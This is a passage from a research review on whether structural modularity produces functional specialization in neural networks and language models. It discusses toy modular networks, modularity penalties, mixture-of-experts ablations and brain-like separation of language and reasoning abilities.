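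Groups of individual neurons look more promising. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) presents a method that finds thousands of small groups in Llama-3.1-8B without anyone specifying the behaviours in advance. These include groups that support grammatical agreement, fixed phrases, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 neurons were both necessary and sufficient for the behaviour within at least one layer. Small functional modules therefore exist in a large language model for at least some behaviours. However, most of the examples are much narrower than "language" or "planning", and for about 90% of the new prompts, no group that small passed the tests.

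## Does forcing a network into separate parts make the parts specialize?

When a densely connected group of neurons has a function, it is hard to tell whether the connections produced it, because training shapes both at once. Researchers can avoid this problem by imposing the structure themselves and then checking what each part does. If structural modularity leads to functional modularity, parts with few connections between them should develop different functions.

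A negative result would show that a network can have separate parts without those parts specializing. It wouldn't refute Ngo's argument, which needs structure to be a sign of function. Structure could be a sign of function without causing it, just as smoke is a good sign of fire but doesn't cause it.

### Two modules and two digits

Béna and Goodman tested this with toy networks made of two modules. In the main experiment, each module has 25 neurons and receives only one of the two handwritten digits. The modules are recurrent, meaning their neurons feed back into one another, so the network processes the images over several time steps. Every neuron connects to all the neurons in its own module, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between modules exist. The researchers choose p, and training then adjusts the weights of the existing connections.

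The network must report one of the digits, and which one depends on whether each digit is odd or even. A module therefore needs only one bit of information (a yes or no) from the other, so the task suits specialized modules about as well as any task could.

The value of Q follows directly from p. A module of n neurons has n² internal connections, counting each neuron's connection to itself, and pn² connections run from each module to the other. The share of connections inside modules is therefore 1/(1 + p). With two equal modules, chance would put half of them there, so

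Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p)/(2(1 + p))

For modules of 25 neurons, this gives:

| p | Connections in each direction, out of 625 | Q (maximum 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 625 | 0 |
| 0.5 | about 310 | 0.17 |
| 0.1 | about 60 | 0.41 |
| 0.01 | about 6 | 0.49 |
| 0.0016 | 1 | 0.498 |

At p = 0.1, Q is well above the 0.3 that Newman took as a sign of a good division, but the modules were only weakly specialized by all three of Béna and Goodman's measures. Specialization rose sharply only when Q was very close to its maximum. Networks with fewer connections between modules were also less accurate, so the least accurate networks had the most specialized modules.

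A likely reason is that Q compares the number of connections between modules with the number inside them, whereas specialization depends on how much information passes between modules. Sixty connections can carry far more than one bit. Two modules of 100 neurons with p = 0.1 would have the same Q as two modules of 25, but 1,000 connections in each direction instead of about 60. Béna and Goodman found that, when each module had its own input, the number of connections between modules was the main influence on specialization.

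But their measures may understate how much the modules specialize. All three assess how much information a module's activity carries about each digit, and even the ablation measure uses a readout that the researchers trained separately. A module could receive a lot of information about the other digit without using it for the network's own answer.

### What made the modules specialize

Béna and Goodman then varied the inputs, the size of the modules and the layout of the network. Modules specialized more when their inputs were largely unrelated. If the two digits were usually the same, recognizing one was almost enough to know the other, and specialization disappeared. Specialization was stronger when they replaced the digits with letters and drew each module's letters from a different part of the alphabet, so that learning to read one set helped less with the other.

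Limiting the number of neurons also encouraged specialization. Even when both modules saw both digits, so that the input did not divide the work between them, they specialized to some extent if each was too small to recognise both digits alone. With more neurons, each module could learn the whole task, so dividing it was less necessary.

Specialization also depended on how the modules produced an answer. It increased when their output had to pass through a layer of only five neurons, perhaps because the output layer could then do less of the computation. It was lower when each module gave its own answer and the network used the more confident one. In those networks, one module often determined every answer while the other supplied context. This is arguably a division of labour, but it scores low on measures of whether each module handles one digit.

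It isn't clear how these conditions apply to a language model. The subjects it learns about overlap heavily, since a legal contract and a short story share much of their vocabulary and grammar. It has a huge number of neurons but may still have too few for everything it has to learn.

Specialization can change while a network is processing a single input. In networks with many connections between modules, it collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate. It declined no further when the images were clear and unchanging, but kept falling when they were noisy, because each time step brought new information worth sharing. In another experiment, the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit was visible, the module meant for the other digit began to specialize in the visible one as well.

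The same ablation or probe can therefore give different results from one moment to the next. If large models behave similarly, someone monitoring a deception module would need to know where the module is and when its activity indicates deception.

The networks are small and the task is simple, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that Q may not be the best measure of structure. But *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* also stresses that a modular design does not guarantee specialized modules. That paper is a theoretical study of much simpler modules, whose outputs are linear functions of their inputs.

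### Penalising connections between groups

Béna and Goodman built the separation in from the start. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, created it through training, and did so in language models as well as image classifiers. Their score, C, is the share of squared connection weight that stays inside groups:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

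In the four-neuron example used earlier for n-cut and Q, the good grouping keeps two connections of weight 3 inside groups and cuts one of weight 1, so C is 18/19, or about 0.95. Because C uses squared weights, one strong connection between groups lowers it more than several weak ones with the same total weight. For k equal groups chosen at random, C is about 1/k.

Ordinary networks scored barely better than that. In a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the best division into two groups that the clustering method found had a C of 0.6, compared with 0.5 by chance. Pythia-70m, a small language model, gave a similar result for two groups and was at about the level of chance for four or more:

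| Number of groups in Pythia-70m | Chance | Before the penalty | After two rounds of training with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The last column shows the effect of changing the training objective. Golechha and colleagues penalised the weights between groups of neurons as well as errors, so training weakened those connections wherever doing so added little error. They cut each layer into equal blocks of neighbouring neurons, because starting from groups found by an algorithm made no lasting difference. If arbitrary blocks can become almost isolated this easily, isolation by itself reveals little about what a block does.

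The researchers switched off all but one block in a layer to test whether the remaining block was sufficient for a task, and switched off only one block to test whether it was necessary. In the CIFAR-10 network, one of the four blocks was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks, and another was mainly responsible for recognizing ships. But blocks in networks trained without the penalty also specialized in particular classes, so this result alone doesn't show that the penalty caused the specialization.

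The penalty did not clearly make blocks in the language models more specialized. When Gemma answered chemistry questions, its blocks hardly specialized in any category of question with or without the penalty, and the penalized model performed worse. In GPT-2 and Pythia, one block alone usually couldn't handle an example, again with or without the penalty. One GPT-2 experiment might suggest that blocks specialized in individual pieces of text, but Golechha and colleagues interpret the graph of its results in opposite ways in their main text and appendix, so it is weak evidence either way.

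This result may not generalize far. In the language models, the penalty applied to the MLP blocks but not the attention blocks, which could still mix information from different groups. The GPT-2 and Pythia tests also switched off groups in only one layer. Modules that stayed separate through many layers might specialize more, and Golechha and colleagues suspect that they may have looked at the wrong scale.

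Separation did make the image networks easier to analyse in another way. The researchers extracted a circuit for each CIFAR-10 class by removing connections that made no difference to it. Circuits in the ordinary network had on average 61% more parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) than those in the penalised one. The penalised connections made up less than 0.4% of the network, so losing them can't directly account for the difference. Structural modularity might therefore help an analyst by leaving less to inspect, even if it doesn't give each module an identifiable function.

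### Branches in image networks

Older image networks offer more encouraging evidence. AlexNet, a 2012 network that recognises objects in photographs, was split across two graphics cards because it was too big for one. In most layers, the neurons on one card had no connections to those on the other. After training, the first-layer neurons on one card mostly detected edges regardless of colour, while those on the other mostly detected colours. The same division appeared in every training run, although both halves received the same images and nobody had designed them to specialise.

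Chelsea Voss and colleagues named this "branch specialization" in a 2021 article and found it in other image networks, where similar features gathered in the same branch. They also saw signs of the same organisation in networks without branches. They think branches mostly strengthen a division that training already tends to produce.

This is compatible with Béna and Goodman's results, because AlexNet's halves were almost completely separate in most layers, and the toy modules specialized at that extreme. But detecting edges and colours is very different from planning or deception, so branch specialization supports Ngo's second link much more than his third.

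### What experts specialize in

Mixture-of-experts language models, in which a router sends each token to a few experts, test the idea at a much larger scale. Experts in the same layer have no direct connections to each other, but they aren't completely separate because they all read from and add to the same residual stream. They are still much more separate than any modules a clustering algorithm has found in an ordinary network.

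The experts come to differ. In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model describe hundreds of experts in three mixture-of-experts models, based on the texts that activated each one most. A second language model then used each description to predict which new texts would activate the expert. Most descriptions scored above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

The experts' tasks are often surprisingly specific. One expert helps close brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language, another completes chemical names ending in "-ine" or "-ase", and a third responds to the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Some experts cover wider subjects, such as patents and legal documents, but Herbst and colleagues conclude that most perform narrow tasks rather than represent whole fields such as biology.

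They also measured specialization without using descriptions. They sorted the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of similar words and checked how far each expert's output differed from its layer's average. In late layers, experts looked much more specialized with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones. Part of this difference comes from the measure itself, since narrow groups can reveal contrasts that broad ones average out, but the examples also suggest that the experts specialize narrowly.

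The causal evidence in this study is weaker. Herbst and colleagues estimated how much 30 of the experts contributed directly to a predicted word, and found that the expected expert was usually among the largest contributors. They did not remove the experts to see what the model could no longer do. If they had, other experts might have been able to take over.

Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed experts from Cohere's Command A+, a model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer, eight of which are used for each token. For each of six kinds of text, they recorded which experts received unusually many tokens and chose a family of 16. They fixed the families and the criteria for success before removing any experts, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

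After each ablation, they measured the model's average surprise at the next token, which is higher the less probability the model gave to the correct one. A family counted as a module if removing it raised surprise on its own subject more than removing 16 random experts did, and at least three times as much as on any related subject:

| Family removed | Increase on its own subject | Threshold from random experts | Largest increase on another subject |
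|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 1.80 | 0.64 | 0.43 (English) |
| Spanish | 1.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 (Arabic) |
| Chinese | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.37 (English) |
| Mathematics | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.08 (general reasoning) |
| Code | 0.49 | 0.08 | 0.17 (mathematics) |
| General reasoning | 0.10 | 0.19 | not reported |

Only the Arabic family passed once Salomone and colleagues allowed for sampling error. An increase of 1.80 means the model gave the correct Arabic tokens about a sixth of the probability it gave them before. Spanish and mathematics passed a looser version of the test that ignored sampling error, though Spanish barely passed. Spanish narrowly failed even that version when the researchers repeated the experiment with the model's weights at full numerical precision.

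The choice of measure also affected the result. Removing the mathematics family raised surprisal mostly on mathematics, but question-answering scores fell by 16 percentage points in mathematics and 11 in general reasoning. The mathematics figure is rough because 16 points is only four of 25 questions. Still, an analyst who measured only surprisal could easily have concluded that mathematics had its own module.

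Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic separates well because its script and vocabulary are distinctive, so the router can detect it from the surface of the text. Mathematics, code and general reasoning probably share much of their computation. If so, experts separate kinds of input better than kinds of thinking. Researchers would then be less likely to find an expert for deception, because a lie and a true statement can look almost the same in writing.

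The study may have missed some modules, however. It appears to have defined each family by expert number and switched off the experts with the same 16 numbers in every layer. The numbering is arbitrary, so expert 30 in one layer has no special relationship with expert 30 in the next. This method would miss a mathematics module whose experts have different numbers in different layers.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) also averages over layers, so it has the same weakness. But it shows that models with separate experts can differ in how much those experts specialize. In one Qwen model, 56% of experts received measurably more of either Hebrew or English text, compared with about a quarter in a Nemotron model.

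Training can affect how parts specialize even when the architecture stays the same. *Cosine-Similarity Routing with Semantic Anchors for Interpretable Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2025) compares models with 256 experts per layer. One expert specialized in words like "hurricane" and "cyclone". Experts ended up with more closely related words when training began by sending each token to one expert rather than two. This held for both routing methods compared.

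### Teaching the parts their jobs

The designers of these language models did not specify what each expert should do, but AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) did in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*. They took existing language models with up to 3 billion parameters and made four copies of every layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. Three copies correspond to the brain's networks for language, demanding reasoning and theory of mind. The fourth, for knowledge of the world, is modeled on the default mode network, which is active when people rest, remember or imagine.

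Training then had three stages:

1. The researchers collected 3,055 worked answers to reasoning problems and had GPT-4o label each sentence as language, logic, social or world. Each expert learned only from the sentences with its label.
2. They froze the experts and trained the router on the same examples, so that it learned which expert to use.
3. They trained the whole model on 939,000 ordinary examples without labels. From then on, the router was free to send tokens anywhere.

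The specialization largely survived the third stage, although the labelled examples made up only about 0.3% of the total. The router sent arithmetic mainly to the logic expert and stories about people mainly to the social one. It also used the social expert more for sentences that human raters judged to be more about someone's thoughts (a correlation of 0.7).

Ablation supports some of these labels better than others. Removing the logic expert greatly reduced scores on two sets of mathematics problems, while removing the social expert slightly improved them. Removing the language expert harmed performance on every benchmark, possibly because the early layers relied on it for all kinds of text. People can lose their language network and still reason, so the language expert does not match it.

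AlKhamissi and colleagues also searched for the experts with localizer tests like those neuroscientists use. The test for demanding reasoning identified the logic expert. The language test mostly identified the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The theory of mind test did poorly at identifying the social expert, but this result is hard to interpret because the test used only ten pairs of texts, compared with 240 for language.

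Two comparisons help separate the effect of the architecture from the effect of the training method. The researchers trained another model with the same four copies of each block and the same texts, but without assigning sentences to experts. They describe this model as lacking brain-like specialization, so the separate parts did not acquire these jobs by themselves. They also used their full training method on experts that shared one attention block and differed only in their feed-forward blocks. At some model sizes, these experts did not specialize clearly. Assigning sentences to experts determined what each one would do, but the experts also had to be separate enough to specialize reliably.

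*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* is good evidence that people can create modules with familiar names, with little or no loss of performance in the models tested, but not that an ordinary language model would divide its work the same way. The model has a social expert because its designers wanted one and could label examples for it. Gradient routing, which limits which parts of a network particular training data can change, also depends on people to choose those parts.

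Prompting or further training can produce specialization without separate parts. *Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) used these two methods to turn whole language models into experts in different cognitive domains, then used each expert's activity to predict activity in human brain regions. In all 18 combinations of model, method and brain dataset, experts did better than chance at predicting the regions for their own domain, and 12 of these results were individually significant. But each expert is an entire model, so nobody could remove its speciality by cutting out a module.

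## Do language models separate abilities as the human brain does?

The experts in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* have a division of abilities similar to the human brain's because researchers labelled some of their training data according to that division. An ordinary language model has no separate experts and gets no such labels, so any similar division has to form during training. Researchers first looked for a division between language and other abilities, because the brain's language network responds very little to arithmetic, logic or music.

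Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues supplied two terms for studying this question in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023). Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of language right, including grammar, word endings and word meanings. Functional linguistic competence means using language to achieve something, which may take logic, knowledge of the world or guessing what someone is thinking. In people, the language network handles formal competence, and other networks contribute much of functional competence. Language models of the time wrote fluently but reasoned badly, and Mahowald and colleagues thought separating the two kinds of competence might help.

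A language model's activity can predict how the human language network will respond to new sentences, so models and brains must represent sentences in partly similar ways. But this doesn't show that a model keeps language apart from other abilities, because the same neurons in the model could also be doing arithmetic.

### A brain scanner's test for language

Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues, several of whom later built *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, applied the neuroscientists' localizer to ordinary language models in *The LLM Language Network* (2025). They gave each model sentences and lists of non-words, and selected the neurons whose activations differed most between the two. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which builds on their method, ablating the selected neurons significantly impaired the models on language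 tasks. The neurons' activity also predicted human brain responses better than the activity of random neurons did.

In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) doubt that these neurons form a language network. A few neurons in a language model have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer, and a search for large differences in activation tends to select these outliers. Even rounding their values can ruin a model's performance, so setting them to zero might damage language only because it damages all of the model's abilities.

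If the selected units are outliers with large activations, ablating them should harm arithmetic as much as grammar. Researchers can check this, but they also need a suitable comparison group. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer* compares the selected units with random units and with units that were barely active during the task. Neither comparison fully rules out the outlier explanation, because barely active units are not outliers and a random sample will contain few. A better control would be neurons with equally large activations that don't distinguish sentences from non-words.

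The localizer has been less successful outside language. Han and colleagues describe AlKhamissi's results for reasoning as mixed.

### Circuits for grammar and reasoning

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle compared circuits instead, in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose five formal tasks, such as completing "The keys on the cabinet" with "are", and five functional ones, such as naming a country's capital or tracking which object is in which box.

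Their circuits consist of links between attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. For each task, they estimated how much every link affected the answer, then found the smallest set of top-ranked links that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance with everything else disabled. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of links the circuits shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them.

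The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal circuits, and 0.11 both between two functional circuits and between one of each. For circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.15 means they share about a quarter of their links, and 0.11 means about a fifth. Grammar tasks therefore had only slightly more in common with each other than with reasoning tasks, which is not what one would expect if the model had a single language network.

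The overlap score penalises differences in circuit size. The circuit for subject–verb agreement used 0.71% of the model's links on average, and the largest circuit used 3.00%. Even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one, their score would be only about 0.24.

The tasks also covered very different aspects of language. One required the plural of an invented word, and another required knowing that roses are flowers. More closely related tasks may share more units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), for example, reports overlap between different kinds of grammatical agreement.

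Hanna and colleagues then tested whether one task's circuit could perform another task, a measure they call cross-task faithfulness. This separated formal from functional abilities more clearly. Formal circuits performed other formal tasks better than functional tasks, and functional circuits did the reverse. Two circuits can evidently share few links and still partly perform each other's tasks.

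### The same sum in digits and words

Grammar tasks and reasoning tasks usually differ in vocabulary, so different circuits might reflect different words instead of different abilities. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026) controlled for this in five models with up to 8 billion parameters in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* They asked each model to calculate "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three". In another task, the model had to write the expression out in words without calculating it.

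The circuits for calculating with digits and for calculating with words overlapped relatively strongly. The circuits for calculating an expression and for writing it out were less alike, although the input was identical. The task therefore influenced the circuit more than the symbols did.

Here are some of their cross-task results for Qwen3-8B, using the top 2.5% of links. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the whole model, and 0 means it does no better than a model working from an altered question with a different answer:

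| Circuit taken from | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Subject–verb agreement | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.07 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
| Naming a category | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.94 |

The arithmetic circuits are useless for grammar. The separation is weaker in the other direction, since the agreement circuit scores 0.24 on sums written in digits, 40% of the arithmetic circuit's own score. Kisako and colleagues suspect that a few high-impact links serve many tasks, perhaps by routing information, and they warn that low overlap does not prove that two mechanisms are independent.

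The two language tasks don't form a tight group either. The circuit for naming a category (completing "roses, and other" with "flowers") barely helps with grammatical agreement. In the brain, by contrast, word meaning and grammar both use the whole language network.

Kisako and colleagues also tested whether Qwen3-8B parses sentences and arithmetic expressions with the same circuit, since both have nested structure. They found that it doesn't use the same circuit to work out which words in a sentence belong together and which part of 6 + 2 * 5 to calculate first. The sentence circuit scored 0.18 on parsing expressions, compared with 0.57 for the expression circuit, which in turn scored 0.14 on parsing sentences, compared with 0.69 for the sentence circuit.

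The expression-parsing circuit also scored only 0.24 on actual sums, although a person parses an expression before calculating it. Kisako and colleagues suggest that the models may solve sums from memory or with a collection of shortcuts, without a separate parsing step. Arithmetic can therefore be fairly distinct in a model even if its parts don't match the steps people are taught.

### Forty-six tasks in four domains

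Functional competence covers abilities that depend on different networks in the brain. Han and colleagues therefore divided reasoning into formal, physical and social domains and compared all three with language. Their 46 tasks included grammar, long division, predicting whether a rubber duck floats and predicting how someone feels after losing a competition. They studied six models from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

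Each task consists of minimal pairs, which are pairs of nearly identical prompts with different correct answers. For example, "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", and "The key on the table" with "is". The researchers used only pairs for which the model answered both prompts correctly.

One could find the neurons that matter by patching them one at a time, using activations from the "key" prompt in a run on the "keys" prompt. But these models have between 1.3 and 2.5 million feed-forward neurons, so this would take over a million runs for every pair. Attribution patching estimates the effect of all these replacements at once:

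attribution = (z₁ − z₂) × g

Here z₁ is the neuron's activation on the original prompt and z₂ is its activation on the alternative. The gradient, g, is how fast the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one changes as the neuron's activation changes.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for "keys" and 0.5 for "key", and each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.2, which is the neuron's gradient. Its attribution is 2.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, so replacing its "keys" activation with its "key" activation should reduce the preference by about 0.5. Another neuron's activation might differ just as much between the two words but have no effect on the verb, in which case its gradient and attribution would both be 0.

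The formula is an approximation because it assumes that a neuron's effect changes linearly. It can also miss neurons that a task requires, since a neuron that helps the model understand the question gets an attribution of 0 if it is equally active for both versions. Han and colleagues also measured activations only at the last token before the answer, which leaves out processing earlier in the sentence. Their method is therefore best at finding neurons that help decide between two answers at the end, and two domains could share other neurons that it doesn't detect.

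The researchers added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs in a task and kept the top 0.1%, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then measured the overlap between two tasks by dividing the number of neurons in both sets by the number in at least one. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. In each of the six models, it was 3.5 to 5.9 times as high within a domain as between domains.

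Two sets of 2,000 neurons with 12.9% overlap share about 460 neurons, and two with 3.0% overlap share about 120. Two random sets of that size drawn from the whole network would share about two. So even tasks in the same domain share, on average, less than a quarter of their top neurons, while tasks in different domains share far more than chance would predict. The tasks in a domain use overlapping sets of neurons, with no fixed block that every task uses.

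Han and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort the tasks into four groups based only on their overlaps. They compared these groups with the four domains using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The score was 0.78, so the human categories fit well. But they chose the number of groups in advance, so this doesn't show that the models have exactly four domains.

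### What happens when the neurons are ablated

Han and colleagues tested the estimates by ablation. While the model did one task, they replaced the activations of the top neurons for another. The replacements came from the alternative version of the task the model was doing, so they pushed it towards the wrong answer. On average, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks belonged to the same domain and 2.5 points when they didn't.

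This is a stricter comparison than ablating random neurons, because the neurons from other domains are also important for something. The results differ considerably between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
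| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

Language is the most separate ability, as in the brain. Formal reasoning has the largest effect within its domain. It also contributes most to the overall average, because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 within-domain comparisons. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average loss from 25.9 points to about 19.

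The evidence for separation is weakest for social reasoning. Ablating social neurons lowered scores by 7.9 points on other social tasks and 2.0 points on tasks in other domains, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The damage to social tasks also did not differ significantly between ablating social neurons and ablating other domains' neurons (p = 0.146). None of the social tasks tests whether a model is deceiving anyone.

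The size of the effect depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues compared three kinds in Qwen2.5-32B. These are the losses within each domain:

| Domain | Activation from the alternative prompt | Average activation | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
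| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Replacing the neurons' activations with averages or zeros lowered scores in other domains by at most 1.3 points, so the separation doesn't depend on inserting misleading activations. But switching off the social neurons lowered scores on social tasks by only 1.5 points, which suggests that neurons that can push a model towards a wrong answer aren't necessarily essential to its performance.

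Ablating more neurons does more damage but is less selective. When the researchers ablated the top 5% in the same model, again with activations from the alternative prompt, accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and about 16.6 points across domains.

They also looked at what the damaged model wrote. After setting the top 5% of neurons for one domain to zero, they asked it how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. Without its language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. Without its physical reasoning neurons, it wrote grammatically but wrongly said that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This looks like a double dissociation, though it is a single example.

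### Abilities or subject matter?

Physical problems mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings. So the neurons might be responding to a problem's subject rather than doing the reasoning. Han and colleagues had two answers to this objection.

The researchers first repeated the overlap analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model that can do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It got both versions of a language pair right 77% of the time, but only 3% to 9% of the time in the reasoning domains, where chance was 25%. It scored below chance because it usually preferred the same answer for both versions. They found a weak separation in GPT-2, and most of it disappeared when they left out the language tasks.

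Han and colleagues conclude that the full pattern appears only in models that can solve the problems. Their evidence suggests this, but if GPT-2 barely reacts to the difference between two prompts, attribution patching has little to measure. A lack of clear domains in GPT-2 therefore doesn't rule out subject matter as an explanation for the domains in larger models.

Their second answer, which gives more direct evidence, was to group the tasks by prompt similarity. They measured similarity in four ways, from shared words to a language model's numerical summary of each prompt. The best of these groupings matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39, half the score for grouping by neuron overlap.

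They also found that, after adjusting for how similar the prompts were, pairs of tasks from the same domain still shared more neurons than pairs from different domains, by 0.14 to 0.47 standard deviations. The smallest difference came from a measure designed to match how people judge similarity in meaning. Subject matter may therefore explain part of the overlap, but not all of it.

These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. Physical tasks often end in words like "floats" or "breaks", and social ones in words like "proud", so some of the shared neurons might simply make such words more likely. Kisako and colleagues' comparison of digits and number words is evidence against this explanation for arithmetic, but nobody ran an equivalent test for the physical and social tasks.

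The match with the brain also depends on how the tasks were assigned to domains. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been tested against human brain responses. Moral judgement, for instance, counts as social reasoning because of general findings about the theory of mind network. The models' neurons fit the proposed categories well, but human brain responses to the 46 tasks might not all fit them.

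### Grouping without chosen tasks

Yu and colleagues grouped neurons and texts by activity instead of choosing domains in advance. When they divided the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model into five modules, the texts in each module activated its neurons about half a standard deviation more than average. With 20 modules, the difference rose to 1.1 standard deviations. Their algorithm produced more active and better-balanced modules than standard clustering methods did.

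The modules reportedly cover a wide range of functions, form a hierarchy and occupy distinct places in the network. The algorithm found them without any specification of what to look for, which suggests that neurons in language models have organised patterns of activity. But activity within modules kept rising as the number of modules increased, so it doesn't indicate how many there really are. They are also modules only in the sense that their neurons respond to the same texts.

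By contrast, Bhandari and colleagues found that skills did not group by cognitive function in their Llama-type models. They linked two skills if the same weight matrices were important for both, then compared the resulting groups with psychologists' categories. Adjusted agreement scores stayed close to chance, between about −0.05 and 0.10, however they pruned the models.

They compare the models to the brains of birds and small mammals, in which specialized areas depend heavily on exchanging information. But the way they linked skills to matrices would make it hard to find a cleaner division. To estimate how much a matrix matters for a skill, they multiplied its importance for each set of questions by how often those questions required the skill, then added up the results. If most questions that need working memory also need reasoning, the two skills will appear to use the same matrices even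 if different neurons handle them.

### Two ways to break language

The 2026 study *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* looks for divisions within language by trying to make models produce text resembling two kinds of human aphasia. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, broken phrases, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense.

The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. They also trained it to recognise the kind of gibberish that only a broken model produces. They then asked 11 models to do the same tasks and searched for attention heads to switch off:

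1. They switched off each head alone and ranked the heads by how much the output then resembled the chosen type of aphasia.
2. They switched off more and more heads, in order, until the classifier gave that type a probability above 50%.
3. They restored every head that wasn't needed to keep it there.

This worked in 54 of 66 cases. But the heads for the two types overlapped. Within the same model and task, a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller set also belonged to the other, and the sets shared about three times as many heads as chance would predict. A head that made the text more Broca-like when switched off usually made it more Wernicke-like too.

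The effects also depended on the prompt. On other tasks, the damage harmed the models' language but produced the intended type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers. The researchers had therefore found heads that mattered for language in general, and a combination of heads whose damage made the models tell one particular story in one style, but not a module for grammar or for meaning.

This doesn't conflict with Han and colleagues' result, because both types of aphasia are problems with language. A model could keep language fairly separate from physical reasoning while using much of the same machinery for grammar and meaning. The human language network is similar. The comparison with patients is contested, however, and Nathan Roll and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the errors of damaged language models do not genuinely resemble human aphasia.

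### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have measured different parts of different models, and they have used the word "function" in different ways:

| Study | Unit | How researchers chose or linked the units | Largest model, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanna and colleagues | Links between heads and feed-forward blocks | Effect on the answer | 8 billion |
| Kisako and colleagues | Links between heads and feed-forward blocks | Effect on the answer | 8 billion |
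| Han and colleagues | Neurons | Effect on the answer | 123 billion |
| Yu and colleagues | Neurons | Activity on the same texts | 7 billion |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weight matrices | Importance for the same skills | 7 billion |
| *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* | Attention heads | Effect on the style of a story | 13 billion |

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the units examined in each study. Han and colleagues looked at individual neurons and found those for their four domains mostly in the same middle and late layers, where different neurons within a block served different domains. A feed-forward block in their models contains about 28,000 to 33,000 neurons. Bhandari and colleagues treated each of a block's weight matrices as one unit, so they would have missed this kind of separation even if their models had it.

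For two language tasks, Han and colleagues found a 9.9% overlap in neurons, and Hanna and colleagues found a fairly similar median overlap of 15% in the links between blocks that make up circuits. The two studies differ much more on the overlap between language and other abilities, which was 1.0% for neurons and 11% for links. Two abilities can share a link without sharing any neurons, for example if grammar and arithmetic use different neurons in the block it leads to.

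How separate the abilities look also depends on how many units a study includes. Han and colleagues found over four times as much overlap within domains as across them when they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, but only 1.4 times as much when they kept the top 5%. In Hanna and colleagues' circuits, which contained roughly 1% to 3% of the links, the ratio of formal overlap to mixed overlap was also about 1.4. The specialized neurons appear to be a small minority among many that contribute a little to all kinds of tasks, so a study that includes all of them will find a more entangled system than one that includes only the top neurons.

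Differences between models are harder to assess because no study ran the same analysis on all of them. Bhandari and colleagues used older and smaller models than Han and colleagues, and those models may have been worse at some of the skills. But size can't explain all the differences, since Kisako and colleagues found a fairly clear division between language and arithmetic in models with at most 8 billion parameters.

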